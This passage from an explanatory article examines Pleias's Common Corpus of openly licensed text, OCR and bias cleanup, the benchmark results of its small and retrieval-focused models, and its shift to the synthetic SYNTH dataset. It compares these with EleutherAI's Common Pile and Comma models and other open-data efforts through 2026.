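|---|---|---|
| Public domain books and newspapers, and Wikisource | 927 | 46% |
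| Government, financial and legal documents | 388 | 19% |
| Program code | 335 | 17% |
| Academic texts | 222 | 11% |
| Wikipedia, YouTube transcripts, question-and-answer forums and other open web text | 132 | 7% |
| Total | 2,003 | 100% |

Administrative and academic documents made up 30% of the corpus, or about 610 billion tokens. But old books and newspapers were still the largest part, accounting for 56% of the text excluding code.

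Most of the newer documents are also formal, so a model can learn from them how a regulator describes a merger but not how people ask a friend for advice. The forums and video transcripts are less formal, but they belong to the smallest part of the corpus. Pleias compared the collection with the thousand largest sites in FineWeb, a popular dataset of filtered web pages, and reported in the *Common Corpus* paper that fewer than 2% of the pages overlapped. Common Corpus can therefore add new material to web text, but a developer who uses it alone misses most of what people write online.

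### Repairing scans and removing old prejudice

Old text also suffers from digitisation errors, a problem Langlais did not raise in the interview. Libraries digitise books and newspapers with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns a picture of a page into text. On faded paper or in narrow columns, OCR confuses letters, splits words and runs neighbouring articles together. A model trained on this text learns the errors along with the language.

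Pleias built a tool that estimates how much of a document is damaged and a 400-million-parameter model that marks individual errors. In one example, the tool rated a French document at 59%, while the French National Library estimated that 85% of the words were valid. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a library's estimate can make a scan look cleaner than it is.

Besides OCRonos, the corrector built on Llama 3, Pleias trained a much smaller one from scratch. It has only 124 million parameters, according to *Pleias Releases Common Corpus, The Largest Open Multilingual Dataset for LLM training*, an announcement by the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research bodies that promotes open AI. Pleias made it small so that it could process huge collections quickly.

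The corrections did not fully solve the problem. When Pleias prepared training examples for its 2025 models, it left out the digitised newspapers because their quality was poorer, although newspapers had been a major part of the first release.

To address the ethical problem, Pleias trained a classifier called Celadon on two million samples that another model had labelled. Celadon scores a passage for bias about race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, and disability, and for violence and abuse. Pleias removed the most harmful passages or had a model rewrite them. Celadon should catch slurs and open abuse, but it is less likely to catch a polite editorial from 1905 that assumes women should not vote.

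### How much does old text hold a model back?

The best evidence comes from Talkie, a model unrelated to Pleias. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released it in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained only on English text published before 1931. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, noted that the base model's training data is entirely out of copyright in the United States. OpenAI had called something close to this "an interesting experiment".

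The developers also trained a second model with the same design on modern web text from FineWeb. It did better on standard tests, partly because many questions concern things that did not exist in 1930. When the developers removed those questions, the gap roughly halved, according to the technology blog The Daily Pac (2026). The two models were close on basic language understanding and working with numbers. The developers attributed the remaining gap mainly to OCR errors and differences in subject matter.

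So old text seems to damage a model's knowledge more than its basic command of language. That supports Langlais's remedies, because recent government documents, papers and encyclopaedia articles can supply much of the missing knowledge. It also suggests that scanning errors, which he did not mention to Euronews, matter about as much as the dated language he did mention.

### What the first Pleias models could do

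The three Pleias 1.0 models of December 2024 were base models, which continue a text but have not been trained to follow instructions. Pleias later acknowledged that they were not directly usable in products. However, they took little computing power to train. The smallest took 2,944 hours on H100 chips, Nvidia processors for training AI, and the middle one took 23,040.

The *Common Corpus* paper gives these two models' scores on three tests, each covering several languages. The model must choose which of two sentences is grammatical, which of two endings fits a story, and which of two events caused or followed from a given event. Pleias ran the tests itself, with standard public software.

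| Model | Parameters | Grammar (MultiBLiMP) | Story endings (XStoryCloze) | Cause and effect (XCOPA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 350 million | 77.4% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 270 million | 76.2% | 53.3% | 54.4% |
| XGLM (Meta) | 564 million | 71.1% | 53.7% | 55.0% |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 560 million | 68.3% | 53.2% | 54.1% |
| Pleias | 1.2 billion | 79.7% | 52.6% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 1 billion | 79.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% |
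| XGLM (Meta) | 1.7 billion | 71.0% | 56.9% | 57.4% |
| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | 1 billion | 69.9% | 51.7% | 51.8% |

Langlais and his co-authors conclude that their models "perform comparably" to others of their size. This is true for grammar, where the smaller Pleias model beats several larger ones, but generous for the other two tests. The smaller model comes last in its group on both, and at choosing story endings it hardly beats the 50% expected from guessing. The larger model beats only OLMo, which was trained mainly on English. Models trained on this corpus seem to learn the form of many languages well but everyday common sense poorly, which fits the corpus's shortage of informal text.

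### Answering from supplied documents

Pleias got better results by using its models for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds relevant passages and the model answers from them. Because the model does not need to remember the facts, a small one that is good at using the passages can compete with a larger one that has memorized more.

Pleias reported that the larger of its two RAG models from December 2024, with 1.2 billion parameters, scored between Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on a test Pleias had designed. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second attempt, in April 2025. The researchers trained the 350-million and 1.2-billion-parameter models further on about 9.5 billion tokens of examples. To make the examples, they took excerpts from Common Corpus and had a version of Google's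 Gemma 3 write a question that each excerpt could answer. A search program found other passages on the same subject, and Gemma then wrote out the reasoning and an answer that quoted its sources. In some examples the researchers hid the needed source so that the model would learn to refuse, or switched languages so that it would learn to translate.

They tested the models on three public question sets based on Wikipedia. HotpotQA has 7,405 questions and 2WikiMultiHopQA has 12,557, all with ten passages each, while MuSiQue has 4,185 with twenty. A typical question asks whether two people come from the same country, so the model has to combine two passages and ignore the others. Gemma 3 12B judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

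The Pleias models had the best results on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On HotpotQA they were comparable to the best models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. Their results on MuSiQue were weaker. On 864 questions that both Qwen 7B and Llama 8B got wrong, the smallest Pleias model gave a fully or partly correct answer to 407. On French, German, Italian and Spanish translations of HotpotQA, the Pleias models performed almost as well as in English, while the other models' performance fell by between 10% and 35%.

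These are impressive results for models that can run on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. But Pleias ran the comparison and had trained its models for this kind of task, while the others were general models. Gemma also wrote the training answers and graded the test, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. Langlais and colleagues published every answer and grade, so others can check for this. They also conceded that most of the extra passages in these tests are unrelated to the question, which makes the tests easier than real searches. When asked about the wife of the chess player Magnus Carlsen, whom no source mentioned, the model sometimes began recounting his biography instead.

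### SYNTH and the turn to synthetic data

Synthetic text supplemented the corpus used to train the Pleias 1.0 models, and a year later it had replaced the corpus altogether. Pleias's announcement *SYNTH* (2025), published on 10 November, presented a training dataset that other models had written by turning some 50,000 important Wikipedia articles into exercises with worked reasoning. The exercises include arithmetic, translation, conversations and creative writing, but not code. The released version has about 75 billion tokens.

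Pleias trained two models on SYNTH. Monad has 56 million parameters and took less than six hours to train. Baguettotron has 321 million and was trained on 200 billion tokens, more than two passes through the data. Pleias tested both on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HotpotQA. Pleias' *Baguettotron*, the model's description page, says that the model comes close to a Qwen model with 600 million parameters and clearly beats a Gemma model of similar size. These are again the company's own tests, and because SYNTH consists largely of exercises, exam-like tests probably make the models look better than they are.

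Pleias also said that its models used 10 to 50 times less data than others with similar or lower scores. This counts only the data used to train the small models themselves, and the models that generated the exercises were trained on far more. The announcement lists Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-OSS as models whose makers allow such reuse, and the latest Qwen models had been trained on 36 trillion tokens. SYNTH therefore shows that a small model can be trained with relatively little data using a strong model and an open encyclopaedia, but not that open text alone is enough, because the strong models were trained on text that their makers have not published.

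Langlais explained his reasons for this change in a talk a month later. In his slides, *Open Data Flows* (Langlais, 2025), he wrote that open datasets can be high quality but are too small, and that synthetic generation lets developers expand them indefinitely. Under the heading "Reality hit", he wrote "Most people don't care (even regulators)", apparently about the openness of training data.

*MixtureVitae* (2025) offers some outside support for this approach. It describes a dataset that combines openly licensed text with synthetic text and reasoning exercises. Models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of this dataset did better than models trained on FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb. But the dataset also includes text that its makers consider usable under Europe's text and data mining exception, so it is less strict than Common Corpus.

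### The Common Pile and Comma

In June 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, the University of Toronto and other institutions published the closest outside test of Langlais's idea, *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025). They assembled eight terabytes of mostly English text from 30 open sources. They were stricter than Pleias about licences and excluded all text written by language models.

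*The Common Pile v0.1* first compares identical models of 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset, so that any difference in the scores would come mainly from the data. The model trained on the Common Pile beat the one trained on Common Corpus on every test. The model trained on FineWeb did best on most tests. The Common Pile model won on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, but did much worse on questions about everyday situations. According to the paper, one of these everyday tests depends heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sport, subjects that open collections rarely cover.

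The comparison was somewhat unfair to Common Corpus. The tests were in English, and only about 48% of Common Corpus is English, so its model was trained on roughly half as much useful text. Kandpal and colleagues had also filtered their own data carefully and given more weight to the best sources. Still, Pleias's own scores show the same weakness in common sense.

They then trained two larger 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma. The one trained on one trillion tokens beat older models of the same size and budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests, and was especially good at code. The one trained on two trillion was competitive with Llama 2 7B. To reach two trillion, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, which probably held the model back.

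This is much stronger evidence than Pleias's models provide, because Comma is a general model and the tests cover a wide range of skills. The team tested its own models, but anyone can repeat the work using the public data and code. Willison (2025), in *Comma v0.1 1T and 2T*, welcomed the models as "some promising LLMs to try out" after a long wait. The Comma models are of little use outside English.

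### How far behind are they in 2026?

The larger Comma model still appears to be the strongest general model trained strictly on open text. Several newer projects come close to qualifying or are weaker:

| Model | Date | Why it does not replace Comma |
|---|---|---|
| TinyComma 1.8B | February 2026 | Also trained on the Common Pile, but weaker than Comma |
| GPT-NL (Netherlands) | February 2026, beta version | Also uses newspaper archives that publishers supplied |
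| Talkie 13B | April 2026 | Knows nothing after 1930 |
| Prelude 9B (OpenEuroLLM) | 3 December 2026 | Training data is public, but not shown to be all openly licensed |

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) gives the TinyComma results. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) describes an agreement covering more than 30 news titles. This makes GPT-NL legal by permission, which is a different approach from Langlais's. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports that GPT-NL beats GPT-3, a 2020 model, at summarising. In *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model*, Faisal (2026) reports that Prelude's makers trained it on ten trillion tokens and published the data under an open licence. But as Kandpal and colleagues explain, a licence on a collection does not change the copyright in each document.

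Comma is far behind the leading models. It matches Llama 2 7B, the smallest model in a family Meta released in July 2023, which puts it more than three years behind. Kandpal and colleagues also compared it with Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size from 2025, which scored higher on most tests. Qwen3 8B took about 20 times as much computing to train, based on an estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Its lead therefore reflects more computing as well as different data, and nobody has separated the two effects at that scale.

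Talkie allows a more direct comparison with recent models. *Chronologic* (2026) tested how well models represent the past, which should suit a model trained only on texts from the past. When the models had to write their own answers, recent reasoning models scored above 90% on knowledge questions and on filling gaps in a text. Talkie was not among the strongest, though it beat OpenAI's older GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared in a given period.

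A larger model trained on Common Corpus is possible in principle. Langlais and his co-authors write that the corpus is "only large enough to train small models currently", but this depends on how many tokens a developer uses per parameter. The Chinchilla rule, which balances model size against training data for a fixed amount of computing, recommends about 20. By that rule, the corpus's two trillion tokens would suit a model with 100 billion parameters. Developers now use far more, and the smallest Qwen3 model was trained on 3,000 times the recommended amount. A 100-billion-parameter model trained on Common Corpus would probably be much better than anything Pleias has made. But it would need over 30 times the computing of the company's 1.2-billion-parameter model, and would still be trained on far less data than its rivals.

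### Which claims did Langlais make?

Readers can easily confuse the claim that a developer can legally train a model on open text with the stronger claims that such a model is useful for a narrow task and that it can match the best models. Langlais has publicly made the first two claims.

| Claim | His public statement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A developer can train a model on open text alone | The Pleias 1.0 announcement, which he co-signed | December 2024 |
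| Such a model is useful for a narrow task | The paper on answering from documents, as first author | April 2025 |
| Such a model can match the best | None found | – |

He made both in his company's publications. When he spoke to Euronews about competition with OpenAI, he expressed a hope about the market but did not claim that his models would be as good. Others had higher hopes. When the enlarged corpus came out in November 2024, Willison wrote that it might finally lead to "a GPT-4 class model" without unlicensed text.

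A year later, Pleias was more modest, writing in the *SYNTH* announcement that fully synthetic training "will not (yet?) realistically build a 'gpt-5 at home'". It suggested using small models to prepare a company's documents for large models made by other firms.
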